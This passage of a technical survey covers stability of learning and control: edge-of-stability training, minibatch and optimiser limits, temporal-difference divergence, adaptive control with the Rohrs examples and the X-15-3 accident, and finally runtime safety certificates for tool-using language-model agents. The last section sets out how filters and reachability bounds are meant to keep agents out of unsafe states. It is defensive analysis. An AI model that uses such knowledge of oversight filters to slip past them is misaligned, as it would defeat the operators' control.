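At the edge, σ² must have the value that keeps S at 2/η. Solving for σ² and substituting it gives the central flow, which keeps only the part of ∇L perpendicular to ∇S. Along this flow, the loss falls at η times the squared length of that perpendicular part, so it never rises. If −∇L and ∇S are 60 degrees apart, the loss falls at 75% of the gradient flow's rate.

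When the weights oscillate along one direction, the observed training loss is higher than the loss along the central flow by σ²/η, where σ² is the variance of the oscillation and η is the learning rate. With η = 0.01 and σ² = 0.001, the oscillation adds 0.1. On several kinds of network, the central flow accurately predicted the path of the weights, the size of the oscillations and the smoothed loss. It was less accurate for large steps and when the loss had large spikes. The derivation is informal and covers only full-batch training.

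Researchers have since worked on both the derivation of the central flow and the details that averaging removes. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) derives the central flow with perturbation theory. The derivation cannot let η go to zero, as derivations of the gradient flow do, because the threshold 2/η would go to infinity and training would never reach the edge. *Edge Flow* (2026) models the size of the oscillation with its own differential equation, so the oscillation lags behind the sharpness. This lag reproduces the overshoot and damped swings that occur when training first reaches the edge, which the central flow misses because it holds the sharpness at exactly 2/η.

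### What this means for the decrease condition

At the step sizes people use, the loss rises at many steps, so it is not a Lyapunov function for training. A different function may work. In the two-weight example, |a² − b²| never rises as long as η|r| is at most √2, and in the run above η|r| never exceeds 0.45. The quantity |a² − b²| shows that training moves towards flatter minima, but it is not a Lyapunov function for any single minimum because it is zero along whole lines. We have no such formula for a typical deep network.

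We could also require decrease only over many steps, as the multi-step condition for policies does, or only for the average path. The central flow supports the second option, but a proof about the average path covers the actual weights only if we also bound the distance between the two. Cohen and Damian's group measured that distance and found it small, though a theorem would need to guarantee this.

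The set of weights with sharpness at most 2/η isn't forward-invariant either, since training repeatedly leaves it and returns. Ultimate boundedness of the sharpness, with a bound slightly above 2/η, fits the experiments best.

### Minibatches

Most training computes each gradient from a minibatch, a small random sample of the data, and the randomness lowers the stability limit. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two training examples, whose losses are ½θ² and (3/2)θ². The average curvature is 2, so full-batch descent converges for η below 1. If each step uses one example at random, it multiplies θ by 1 − η or by 1 − 3η. The mean of θ² is then multiplied by 1 − 4η + 5η² at each step, which is below 1 only for η below 0.8.

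At η = 1, the two multipliers are 0 and −2. Almost every run converges but the mean square grows, as in the earlier example with multipliers of 1.5 and 0.5. With 0 and −2, it doubles at every step. Meterez and colleagues distinguish "mean square" stability here from "Lyapunov" stability, by which they mean a bound on the expected logarithm of the distance. This is not Lyapunov's original definition.

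Because of this noise, full-batch sharpness is the wrong quantity to compare with 2/η. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) credits Andreyev and Beneventano with finding the right one, batch sharpness, which averages the curvature of each minibatch's loss along that minibatch's own gradient. Batch sharpness settles at 2/η while full-batch sharpness stays lower, and the same paper offers an explanation for the gap. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) reports that minibatch training with momentum also operates at a stability boundary, whose form depends on the batch size. It tests for this by slightly perturbing a run's settings in the destabilising direction, which makes the loss spike if the run is near the boundary.

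### Large language models

Meterez and colleagues tested checkpoints from the training of a language model with 150 million parameters. At each checkpoint, they replaced the loss with a convex quadratic approximation, froze Adam's rescaling, and continued training on the approximation with the learning rate and batch size multiplied by factors from ¼ to 4. With large batches, raising the learning rate caused divergence, as at the classical edge. With small and medium batches, noise determined the stability limit, and reducing the batch size could also cause divergence. They conclude that most language-model training takes place at either the classical edge or the one determined by noise.

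Two details weaken this conclusion. Meterez and colleagues had to remove the 1% of text sequences with the most extreme curvature, because otherwise almost every setting diverged after a single spike. They also report that concurrent work by Cai and colleagues, on models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, found no edge well below a certain batch size. They attribute the disagreement to Cai's group having varied only the learning rate.

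The quadratic approximation stayed accurate for longer late in training. From the checkpoint at 90% of training, it predicted the fall in the true loss to within 10% for at least another 8% of the training budget, but from the checkpoint at 10%, it failed almost immediately. A stability analysis based on curvature can therefore stop being valid within a small fraction of a run.

Measuring the sharpness of a large model takes a lot of computation, so Kalra and colleagues measure "critical sharpness" instead, which is 2 divided by the smallest learning rate at which the next update would raise the loss. Finding it takes five or six evaluations of the loss. In OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, critical sharpness fell early and then rose through the rest of training. The learning rate η was falling during that rise, so the stability threshold, 2/η, was rising too. The measurements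 therefore show progressive sharpening at this scale, but not that the model was at the edge of stability. In separate experiments on image classifiers and GPT-style language models, Kalra and colleagues saw the sharpness level off near the threshold.

Critical sharpness can also be well below the sharpness. In the example with eigenvalues 20 and 1, the update from (0.05, 1) has equal components in the two directions, so its critical sharpness is 10.5. Any step up to 0.19 would pass the test, although steps above 0.1 are unstable.

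### Adam and Muon

Continuous-time models for Adam are more recent. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) notes that earlier analyses either let the step size shrink to zero, which removes the oscillation, or did not reach the edge of stability. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) compares models for six optimisers, including Adam with and without weight decay. For each optimiser, the simplest continuous limit tracks training below the threshold, but its sharpness keeps rising after that of the real weights levels off.

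*The Road Taken* (2026) reports that leaving out the optimiser's memory shifts the estimated edge by an amount that depends on the optimiser. The paper's corrected measure has so far worked only for full-batch training.

Muon, a newer optimiser, replaces the update for each weight matrix with a nearly orthogonal matrix, which makes the update about equally large in every direction. In *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability*, Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues (2026) found that Muon remained stable on an image task even above the threshold for Adam-type methods. They leave its limit an open question.

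The case of a single weight suggests why the old threshold doesn't apply. Without momentum, Muon's rule in this case moves the weight by η against the sign of the gradient. On the loss ½λw², the weight ends up within η of zero and usually keeps jumping back and forth there. The process is therefore ultimately bounded but not asymptotically stable, whatever the curvature λ is.

*Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that a generalised sharpness still levels off when language models with 22 million to 1 billion parameters are trained with Muon. In gradient descent at the edge of stability, successive updates point in opposite directions along the steepest direction. With Muon, the generalised sharpness does not determine whether updates reverse in this way, which depends on other factors, including the batch size.

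### Two networks with opposed losses

Some training has no single loss to descend. In adversarial training, a generator produces fake data and a discriminator learns to tell them from real data, so one lowers a quantity that the other raises. Take the simplest case, f = xy, where x descends and y ascends. Both update at once:

x → x − ηy, y → y + ηx.

The only equilibrium is (0, 0). The squares of the new values sum to (1 + η²)(x² + y²), so every step moves the pair farther from the origin, for any positive step size. With η = 0.1, the distance doubles in about 140 steps. The finite step causes this instability. In continuous time, the pair would circle the origin at a constant distance, which is stable but not asymptotically stable. If y uses the new value of x instead of the old one, the pair stays bounded for η below 2 but still does not converge.

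A regulariser, an extra penalty in the loss, can restore convergence. Suppose all the real data are at 0, the generator outputs the number x, and the discriminator gives an input z the score yz, with higher scores meaning "more likely fake". The difference between the fake and real scores is xy. If we penalise the discriminator's slope by ½γy², where γ is the penalty's strength, its update becomes y → y + η(x − γy). For γ below 2, the eigenvalues of the update have squared magnitude 1 − ηγ + η², so they are inside the unit circle exactly when γ exceeds η. With η = 0.1 and γ = 1, the distance to equilibrium shrinks by nearly 5% a step on average. Too strong a penalty makes y overshoot, and for η = 0.1 the upper limit on γ is about 20.

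Because the discriminator is flat at the equilibrium, the penalty does not move the equilibrium. If the generator cannot match the data exactly, the best discriminator is not flat, and the penalty shifts the point to which training converges. For real networks, an eigenvalue calculation of this kind proves only local convergence.

### Value learning with shared weights

Learning a value function can diverge too. Temporal-difference learning moves the predicted value of a state towards the observed reward plus the discount factor γ times the predicted value of the next state. Using one prediction to correct another is called bootstrapping.

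*Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018) illustrates the danger with an example by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy. There are two states that share one weight w. The prediction is w for the first and 2w for the second. The first state leads to the second, and in the simplest version the second leads back to itself. All rewards are zero, so the correct weight is zero. If we update only at the first state, with step size α, the target is 2γw and

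w → w + α(2γw − w) = [1 + α(2γ − 1)]·w.

The weight diverges for every γ above ½, because raising the first state's prediction raises its target by more. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the weight grows by 8% a step.

Updates at the second state counteract this because the target there, 2γw, is below the prediction, 2w. If a share p of the updates happens at the first state, the average change in w is proportional to [p(2γ − 1) − 4(1 − p)(1 − γ)]·w.

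| Share of updates at the first state | Diverges for γ above |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 0.5 |
| 50% | 0.833 |
| 10% | 0.974 |

The often-quoted threshold of ½ thus applies only when the second state gets no updates. In a similar example from *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), 99% of the data is at one state and the weight grows at a rate of about 0.97w, which matches the formula for γ = 0.99.

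If the data are on-policy, meaning that they come from running the policy under evaluation, the system spends nearly all its time in the second state and the weight converges. This agrees with a general theorem, cited in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), that temporal-difference learning converges if the data are on-policy and the predictions are linear in the weights. Researchers call the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data the deadly triad. *Learning to Play* (2026) adds that two of the three may be enough for instability.

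According to *Reinforcement Learning*, the divergence occurs because these methods usually do not minimise a fixed objective. The target changes with w, but the update treats it as a constant. If we also differentiated the target, the update in the example would become ordinary gradient descent on ½(2γ − 1)²w², which converges for small α.

### The ordinary-differential-equation method

To prove that value learning converges without a loss to descend, we can replace the noisy updates with a differential equation. Write the algorithm as

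w(n+1) = w(n) + α(n)·[f(w(n)) + noise],

with step sizes α(n) that shrink towards zero, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite, as 1/n does. Later steps are so small that the noise averages out, and the weights follow ẇ = f(w). If they stay bounded and this equation has a globally asymptotically stable equilibrium, they converge to it. Lyapunov functions are therefore useful again, applied to the equation instead of the algorithm.

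Boundedness is the harder part. Borkar and Meyn showed in 2000 that we can establish it from the behaviour of f at large w. Their test uses f∞(w), the limit of f(cw)/c as c goes to infinity. If zero is globally asymptotically stable for ẇ = f∞(w), the weights stay bounded with probability 1, under conditions on f, the noise and the step sizes. For f(w) = 3 − 2w + 10 sin w, the constant and the sine vanish in the limit, leaving f∞(w) = −2w, so the weights are bounded. The original equation ẇ = f(w) has three equilibria, and the test does not show where the weights end up.

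In the two-state example with equal updates, f(w) = (3γ − 2.5)w, so f is its own limit, and the method proves convergence for γ below 5/6. With several weights and linear predictions, the equation is ẇ = b − Aw, and the eigenvalue test determines whether the weights converge. *Backstepping Temporal Difference Learning* (2023) treats temporal-difference learning as a linear system of this kind.

The original theorem required independent noise, but a robot's consecutive states depend on each other. *The ODE Method for Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning with Markovian Noise* (2024) extends the boundedness result to data from a Markov chain, in which each state depends on the one before. *The ODE Method for Asymptotic Statistics in Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds rates at which the mean-square error shrinks.

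The test does not apply to most deep networks. Even for the two-weight loss ½(ab − 1)², the gradient grows as the cube of the weights, so f(cw)/c lacks the finite limit the test requires. Practitioners also tend to keep the step size well above zero, so the weights can at best settle into a neighbourhood of the equilibrium.

### A stable training run can produce an unstable policy

Stable training can produce an unstable policy, even with an ordinary-looking loss. The one-neuron policy with weight w is an example. It stabilises its plant for w between 0.2 and 2.2, and near zero it acts like u = −wx. If we train w to minimise the average of x(k+1)² + ρu(k)² over states with a mean square of 1, the loss is (1.2 − w)² + ρw², a quadratic with a single minimum at w = 1.2/(1 + ρ).

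With ρ = 6, the loss has its minimum at w = 0.171. A step size of 1/14 reaches it in one step from any starting weight, so training is very stable. But the resulting policy multiplies the state by 1.029 at each time step, so every small displacement grows. This happens because the loss covers only one time step ahead and therefore penalizes weak control too little.

Training can produce good policies even when it is unstable or its stability is undetermined. With ρ = 1 and a step size of exactly 0.5, the limit for this loss, a run that starts at w = 0.4 alternates between 0.4 and 0.8 forever and never converges. Both policies still stabilise the plant, shrinking the state at each step to 0.8 and 0.4 of its size, respectively.

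## Controllers that keep learning while they operate

When a controller adjusts its weights during operation, the weights determine how the plant moves, and the plant's motion supplies the data for the next update. A Lyapunov function therefore has to cover the plant's state and the weights together. Most of the methods that Schoellig and colleagues review finish learning before operation begins. Learning during operation is harder and belongs to adaptive control, a field that Vernade and colleagues date to the 1960s.

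### One function for the state and the weight

Take the plant ẋ = ax + u, where a is an unknown constant. The controller is u = −θx, and its single weight θ grows according to

θ̇ = γx²,

where γ > 0 sets the speed of learning. While the state is away from zero, the controller pushes back harder and harder. To prove that this works, choose any k > 0, let θ* = a + k, and try

V = x²/2 + (θ − θ*)²/(2γ).

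The rate of change of V is x·(a − θ)x + (θ − θ*)x². The terms in θ cancel, which leaves V̇ = −kx². The unknown a appears in V but not in the update law, so the controller can run without the value of a.

Since V never rises, x and θ both stay bounded. LaSalle's principle then shows that x converges to zero, because V can stay constant only if x stays at zero. If the plant must also follow a command that changes with time, the equations of motion depend on time, and this form of LaSalle's principle doesn't apply. Control engineers then use Barbalat's lemma, which *Adaptive Control* (Lavretsky, 2024) includes in its review of Lyapunov theory. By the lemma, if a function approaches a finite limit and its derivative is uniformly continuous, the derivative tends to zero. Applied to V, the lemma shows that kx² tends to zero.

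The proof does not show that θ reaches any particular value. In this example, x² + (θ − a)²/γ stays constant along every trajectory, so we can compute the outcome exactly. Every run in the table starts from θ = 0 with a = 1.

| Learning speed γ | Starting x | Largest x | Final θ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1 | 1.05 | 4.32 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 3.32 | 2.05 |

Any final weight above 1 stabilises the plant, and which one we get depends on the initial conditions and γ. In the second row, a displacement of 0.001 from the equilibrium at x = 0, θ = 0 grows to 0.32 before the weight is large enough to stop the growth. A smaller displacement grows to almost the same size, so this equilibrium is unstable, even though every trajectory is bounded and x always converges to zero. The equilibria with θ above a are stable but not asymptotically stable, because each has other equilibria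 arbitrarily close to it.

### Following a reference model

Practical designs usually specify the desired motion with a reference model, a stable system whose motion the plant should match. The controller adjusts its weights using the tracking error e, the difference between the plant's state and the model's. Vernade and colleagues derive the update law for a plant with several states. Let ω be the signals that the weights multiply, B the direction in which the action pushes the state, and P the solution of the Lyapunov equation for the reference model. For a single action, each step changes the weights by −Γω·(BᵀPe), where the matrix Γ sets the learning speed. The Lyapunov function is again a quadratic in the error plus a quadratic in the distance from the ideal weights.

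The derivation assumes that there are ideal weights, fixed values that would make the plant behave exactly like the model. Control engineers call this assumption the matching condition. It fails if, for example, the unknown part of the plant affects a state variable that the motor cannot.

Vernade and colleagues demonstrate the method on a simulated joint whose damping suddenly drops. The equation of the joint is θ̈ + 2ζθ̇ + θ = u, where θ is now the joint's angle and the damping ratio ζ falls from 10 to 0.1 at time 50. The reference model is θ̈ + 20θ̇ + 100θ = 100r, where r is the commanded angle. Matching the coefficients shows that only the weight on the angular speed has to change, from 0 to −19.8. The weights changed quickly at time 50, and the joint kept following the command accurately. However, the simulation included neither disturbances nor dynamics missing from the model, the two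 conditions that cause most trouble.

The cancellation in V̇ also requires continuous time. Suppose a computer updates the first example in steps of 0.01, so that x changes by 0.01(1 − θ)x and θ by 0.1x². From x = 60 and θ = 0, the first step raises θ to 360. The second step then multiplies x by −2.59, and since θ never falls, the state diverges. The continuous-time law converges from the same start. Dividing θ's update by 1 + x² limits its rise to 0.1 a step and restores convergence here. Vernade and colleagues say that rigorous discrete-time proofs typically need such normalisation, small learning speeds or similar changes.

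### How a small disturbance makes the weight drift

Now add a constant disturbance d to the plant, ẋ = ax + u + d. The same V gives

V̇ = −kx² + dx,

which is positive whenever x is between 0 and d/k (for positive d). Close to zero, then, V can rise, and the proof no longer bounds θ.

The weight does grow without limit. Once θ is well above a, the state settles near d/(θ − a), so θ̇ is about γd²/(θ − a)². Integrating gives

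θ − a ≈ (3γd²t)^(1/3).

| Time, with d = 0.1 and γ = 10 | θ − a | x |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 seconds | 3.1 | 0.032 |
| 10,000 seconds | 14 | 0.007 |
| 1,000,000 seconds | 67 | 0.0015 |

An operator who watches only x sees performance improve day after day. If the plant were exactly ẋ = ax + u + d, the growing weight would do no harm, because this plant tolerates any gain above a. Real plants have limits. Suppose that the force v delivered by the motor follows the command u according to

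v̈ + 30v̇ + 229v = 229u.

This motor responds within a fraction of a second, so a designer might reasonably leave it out of the model. With a = 1, the loop's characteristic polynomial is s³ + 29s² + 199s + 229(θ − 1), and its roots all have negative real parts only when θ is between 1 and 26.2. The drifting weight θ reaches 26.2 after about 53,000 seconds (15 hours), and the loop then starts to oscillate about twice a second. The oscillation increases x², which makes θ grow faster. The loop does not recover because the law cannot lower θ.

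### The Rohrs examples

In the early 1980s, Charles Rohrs and colleagues at MIT showed that this weakness was widespread. *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1982) reports an analytical and numerical study of a wide class of adaptive laws. The journal article *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) traces the problem to two "infinite-gain operators" in the equations for the output and weight errors. An operator has infinite gain if no fixed multiple of the input's size bounds the size of the output. The drift example has this property because any constant disturbance, however small, eventually produces an arbitrarily large weight.

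In the best-known example, the designer assumes the plant ẏ = −y + 2u, but the real plant also contains the motor described above. A fixed feedback gain is safe up to 17.0, where the loop oscillates at 16.1 radians per second. A sinusoidal disturbance in the measured output can push an adaptive gain past this limit at any frequency, through drift, and a sinusoidal command can do so at particular frequencies. Commands can have this effect because the derivation of the update law relies on the assumed plant's output lagging a sinusoidal input by at most 90 degrees. At 16.1 radians per second, the real plant's output lags by 180 degrees and so moves in the opposite direction to the input, which can make the law adjust the gain the wrong way.

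Rohrs (1982) concluded in his thesis that none of the adaptive laws he studied could be used with confidence in practice, because they were very likely to become unstable. That judgement fits the unmodified laws, but later designs do better on the same plant. Sumer and Bernstein (2012), in *Robust sampled-data adaptive control of the Rohrs counterexamples*, report that a different adaptive method stabilised the plant and followed a sinusoidal command. This is weak evidence that the method works in general, because it was tested on a single plant that its designers knew in advance.

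### The loss of the X-15-3

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew from 1959 to 1968. Only the third of the three aircraft, the X-15-3, had an adaptive controller, the MH-96 made by Minneapolis Honeywell. A filter picked out the part of the control signal at frequencies where instability was likely to appear. The controller lowered its gains when this part exceeded a threshold and raised them otherwise, which kept them as high as stability seemed to allow. This rule was not derived from a Lyapunov function. Pilots generally rated the X-15-3 as good as the other two aircraft or better, especially during re-entry.

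On 15 November 1967 the X-15-3 broke up and its pilot, Major Michael Adams, died. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, describe it as the only aerospace accident to kill a crew member on a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, give the sequence of events:

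| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 10:30:07 | The aircraft launches from its carrier. |
| 10:31:07 | Arcing in an experiment's motor starts to disturb the electrical system. |
| 10:31:40 | The pilot begins a planned wing-rocking manoeuvre, exceeds the bank angles, and the aircraft starts to drift in yaw. |
| 10:33:53 | The electrical disturbance ends. |
| 10:34:01 | The pilot reports a spin. |
| 10:34:30 | The aircraft leaves the spin and enters an inverted dive. |
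| 10:34:37 | The MH-96 drives the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate. |
| 10:34:54 | The aircraft begins to break up. |

The final oscillation was a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation of fixed size. Barshi and colleagues attribute the destruction of the aircraft to the structural loads it produced, and note that the MH-96 had a known tendency to oscillate when its gains were near their maximum. But the oscillation began 36 seconds after the pilot reported the spin, so it cannot have caused the spin. They blame the loss of control on untested experimental equipment, and on the failure of both the aircraft's design and ground control to warn the pilot about malfunctions and erroneous data. In *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) also emphasise how electrical, flight-control and instrument failures affected the pilot's decisions.

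In their 2008 study *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky give the controller a more central role in the accident. They simulated the aircraft with a reconstruction of the MH-96, and represented the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand control surface after 80 seconds. The simulated aircraft drifted in heading, left its planned path, entered a spin and developed a limit cycle. It did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking and, unlike the real aircraft, it never recovered from the spin. Because the 80% loss is an assumption, the simulation shows only that such a failure could have led to a similar accident.

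Dydek and colleagues then replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller that had a Lyapunov proof. It adds an adaptive part to a conventional controller designed at ten points along the planned flight. Before updating its weights, it subtracts the part of the tracking error caused by saturated actuators. Otherwise it would keep raising gains to no effect. In the same simulated failure, it completed the manoeuvre with nearly normal performance, although the right-hand surface could produce only the effect of 6 degrees of normal deflection, instead of 30.

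From this they conclude that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have ended safely with such a controller, but one simulated failure cannot support that claim. The simulation replaced the pilot with an automatic outer loop, so it did not include his misleading instruments. The stability analysis also linearises the motion around the commanded trajectory, so it guarantees nothing once the aircraft is spinning. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010) write only that the interplay of controller and aircraft "might have led to" the instability.

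### Repairs and what they cost

The drift comes from updating θ in response to a disturbance that no weight can cancel, so the standard fixes limit when or how far θ can change. All the numbers below are for the first example, with a = 1 and γ = 10.

A dead zone stops learning while |x| is below a chosen width. With a width of 0.05 and d = 0.1, the drift stops once θ − a reaches 2, because the state then settles inside the dead zone. The controller does not learn to reduce errors smaller than 0.05. Choosing the width also requires a bound on the disturbance. With the slower motor in the loop, a width of 0.05 keeps the drift below the stability limit only for disturbances up to about 1.26.

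Leakage, also called sigma-modification, makes the weight decay:

θ̇ = γx² − σθ.

V now falls whenever x or θ is large enough, so the loop is ultimately bounded, and the designer need not know a bound on d. But leakage acts even without a disturbance. As θ decays below a, the plant becomes unstable again and x grows until the learning term balances the decay. The loop settles at θ = a and x² = σa/γ. With σ = 0.1, the state ends at 0.1 or −0.1 instead of zero. This residual depends on the unknown a, and Vernade and colleagues object to both leakage and projection on these grounds.

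Projection stops θ at a fixed upper limit. As long as θ* is below the limit, the original proof still works, because blocking an increase in θ at the limit can only make V̇ smaller. So x still converges to zero when there is no disturbance. But if the limit is 5 and the true a is 6, the controller can never stabilise the plant. The X-15 redesign combines the two methods by using a leakage term that acts only when the weights exceed a known constant.

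| Law | Final size of x, no disturbance | Final size of x, d = 0.1 | Final θ, d = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0 | tends to 0 | grows without limit |
| Dead zone of 0.05 | 0 | at most 0.05 | bounded |
| Leakage, σ = 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 1.75 |
| Projection, limit 5 | 0 | 0.025 | 5 |

Vernade and colleagues point to a recent method, deadzone-adapted disturbance suppression, that can make the remaining error arbitrarily small even if the plant's parameters are very uncertain. We should read such results together with their assumptions about the actuator. In the example, under the law u = −θx with d = 0.1, reducing the error below 0.004 requires a gain beyond the slow motor's limit, whichever update law sets it.

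### Persistent excitation

Signals that vary enough to reveal the correct weights also prevent drift. The signals ω are persistently exciting if there are a time T and a number α > 0 such that, for every unit vector c, the integral of (cᵀω)² over every interval of length T is at least α. Informally, every combination of weight errors soon has a detectable effect. If the weights enter linearly and the matching condition holds, the error and the weights then converge exponentially, and a sufficiently small disturbance causes only a bounded error in the weights.

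A constant command does not meet the condition. Suppose one weight multiplies the output y and another the command r, and both signals have settled at 1. If the first weight is too high by 0.5 and the second too low by 0.5, the errors cancel and do not affect the tracking error. A disturbance can move the weights far in this direction without visible effect until the command changes.

In the first example, ω is x itself, so persistent excitation would require that x never settle at zero, where the controller is meant to bring it. Vernade and colleagues compare this conflict to the choice in reinforcement learning between trying informative actions and taking the best known one. They consider the many adaptive control laws that guarantee good tracking without identifying the plant an achievement of the field. A designer who adds a test signal has to keep it at frequencies where the model is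 accurate. In the Rohrs example, a test signal at 16.1 radians per second could cause the instability.

### Networks with fixed features

If the plant contains an unknown nonlinear function, ẋ = f(x) + u, a network can learn it during operation. In the simplest version, f(x) is close to W*ᵀφ(x), where φ is a list of fixed functions and only the weights W change. Lavretsky's course covers sigmoids and radial basis functions, which are bumps centred at different states. The law is

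u = −kx − Wᵀφ(x), Ẇ = γxφ(x).

With V = x²/2 + ‖W − W*‖²/(2γ), the same cancellation gives V̇ = −kx² + xε, where ε is the error of the best possible approximation. This error has the same effect as the disturbance d, so W can drift and the law needs one of the repairs.

The bound on ε also holds only in the region the bumps cover. A complete proof must show that the state never leaves that region, including early on when the weights are still wrong. Ten bumps are enough for many one-dimensional functions, but with six state variables, ten per axis makes a million bumps. Deep networks need far fewer units for many functions because they also learn the features.

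### When the weights enter nonlinearly

For a deep network Φ(x, w), the difference between the ideal and present outputs is no longer proportional to the weight error, so the cancellation fails. The usual remedy is to linearise in the weights. Let J be the row of derivatives of Φ with respect to each weight, which backpropagation computes layer by layer. Then

Φ(x, w*) = Φ(x, w) + J·(w* − w) + R,

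where the remainder R shrinks with the square of the weight error. The update ẇ = γxJᵀ cancels the linear term and leaves

V̇ = −kx² + x(ε + R).

The weight update resembles ordinary gradient descent, but the tracking error x replaces the prediction error on recorded data. To bound R, the designer uses projection to keep the weights in a bounded set. This set has to contain suitable ideal weights w*, which are unknown.

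The remainder R can be large. For the one-weight network tanh(wx) with w* = 1 and x = 1, the output at w = 3 differs from the output at w* by 0.233, and the linear term accounts for only 0.020 of that difference. The unit is saturated at w = 3, so its derivative is close to zero and the weight hardly changes.

With two weights, Φ = v·tanh(wx), the pairs (1, 1) and (−1, −1) compute the same function. From (−0.5, −0.5), at x = 1, the update moves the weights towards (−1, −1). This improves the approximation but increases the distance to (1, 1), so the weight change pushes up a V centred on (1, 1). The proof therefore has to measure the distance to a suitable equivalent pair. From (0, 0), both derivatives are zero, so the weights never move, however large the tracking error is.

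Even then, the feedback term −kx keeps the loop bounded. If the weights are bounded and the network's output differs from f by at most Δ, then |x| eventually falls below any value greater than Δ/k. For f = tanh x and |v| at most 2, Δ is at most 3, so with k = 10 the state ends within about 0.3 of zero. This argument also works if learning is switched off, so a guarantee of ultimate boundedness for an adaptive deep network may come entirely from the feedback. Measuring what learning adds requires comparing the controller's tracking error with its error at the same k when the weights are frozen.

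Some designs remove the remaining error by adding a term −κ·sign(x) to the action, with κ larger than any possible value of |ε + R|. V̇ is then at most −kx², and the state converges to zero. However, the action switches abruptly whenever x changes sign, which can cause vibration.

A compromise is to adapt only the last layer in real time and occasionally retrain the earlier layers on recorded data. The features are fixed between retrainings, so the simpler proof applies there. Each retraining changes the features and therefore the ideal last-layer weights, which can make V jump upwards. The usual argument for systems with jumps would require V to fall between jumps by more than it rises at them. Here V̇ contains no term that shrinks the weight error, so V may hardly fall once x is small. Projection limits the size of each jump, but proving convergence requires a further condition, such as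 persistent excitation or an end to the retraining.

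## Language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, usually a call to a software tool, reads the result and chooses again until the task ends. The model's weights normally stay fixed during the task. The agent is therefore a policy in a closed loop, and its plant is the files, databases and websites it acts on. A Lyapunov proof for this loop would need a state, a distance, an equilibrium or target set, and a function that decreases at every state, all of which are hard to supply.

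### The state

The model chooses each action based on the transcript, which contains the instructions and all tool calls and replies so far. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible transcripts of only 1,000 tokens.

The agent's state also includes saved memory and tool settings, which are not in the transcript but affect what happens next. In *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, Wang (2026) gives the example of an agent that registers a data-formatting tool with a preference for year-first dates. A second agent calls a tool of the same name, expects month-first dates and produces incorrect results, but standard logs show only a successful call.

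In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, Baheri and Wei (2026) replace the agent's transcript with a short list of yes-or-no facts that an engineer chooses, such as whether the agent is inside a protected directory. Ten facts give at most 1,024 states. The method assumes that the probabilities of what follows depend only on these facts and the next action. If the rest of the transcript can change those probabilities by up to η (the sum of the absolute differences), the bound on the risk over T steps rises by at most Tη/2. For η = 0.01 and 50 steps, that is 25 percentage points.

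### The distance

We could measure the distance between two texts by counting the characters that differ. The smallest distance between different texts is then 1. For any ε we can choose δ = ½, and the only text within δ of an equilibrium is the equilibrium itself. Every equilibrium of a deterministic agent is therefore Lyapunov stable under this distance, so proving stability gives us no information about the agent.

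Changing a few characters can have a very large effect, which a useful property would limit. The command "rm -r project/old" deletes one folder inside a project, but adding a space after "project" makes it delete the whole project. Distances based on meaning have a similar problem, since two payment orders that differ only in the account number mean almost the same thing, yet one may send the money to a thief.

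Bounds on a language-model agent's output cannot replace bounds on its effects, because a reply always has a maximum length, whether the agent completes its task or destroys the data.

### The equilibrium or target

A transcript that grows at every step never returns to an earlier state, so it has no equilibrium. If the program keeps only the most recent text, an agent can reach an equilibrium by repeating one sentence forever, but this equilibrium is useless. Most tasks end instead of settling into a steady state, and some mistakes, such as deleting a database that has no backup, are irreversible.

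Baheri and Wei therefore bound the probability of reaching an unsafe state within T steps. A filter lists the actions the agent may take in each state and always allows it to stop and hand over to a human. Let V₀ be 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere. In any state that is neither unsafe nor stopped,

Vₖ(x) = the largest expected value of Vₖ₋₁ at the next state, over all permitted actions.

If a permitted action has a 0.1% chance of causing harm each time, a worst-case agent can repeat it for 50 steps, raising the risk of harm to 4.9%. The bound is the maximum risk over all agents that obey the filter, so an operator can replace the language model without recomputing it.

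In practice the probabilities come from logs, and the method uses the worst values that the data do not rule out. The result can be very cautious. Suppose there are 20 combinations of state and action, the required confidence is 95%, and the logs show 10,000 uses of an action without harm. The published formula still gives an upper limit of 1.8% on the chance of harm per use, or 60% over 50 steps. The earlier calculation for clean random samples would give a limit of only 0.06% per use, or about 3% over 50 steps.

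Baheri and Wei tested seven agents, six of them built on openly available language models, and recorded no unsafe outcomes in 1,050 episodes. If the episodes were independent, the average failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence. A filter that allows an agent only to stop would meet every safety limit, so Baheri and Wei also try to keep the actions that the task needs.

### A decrease at every state

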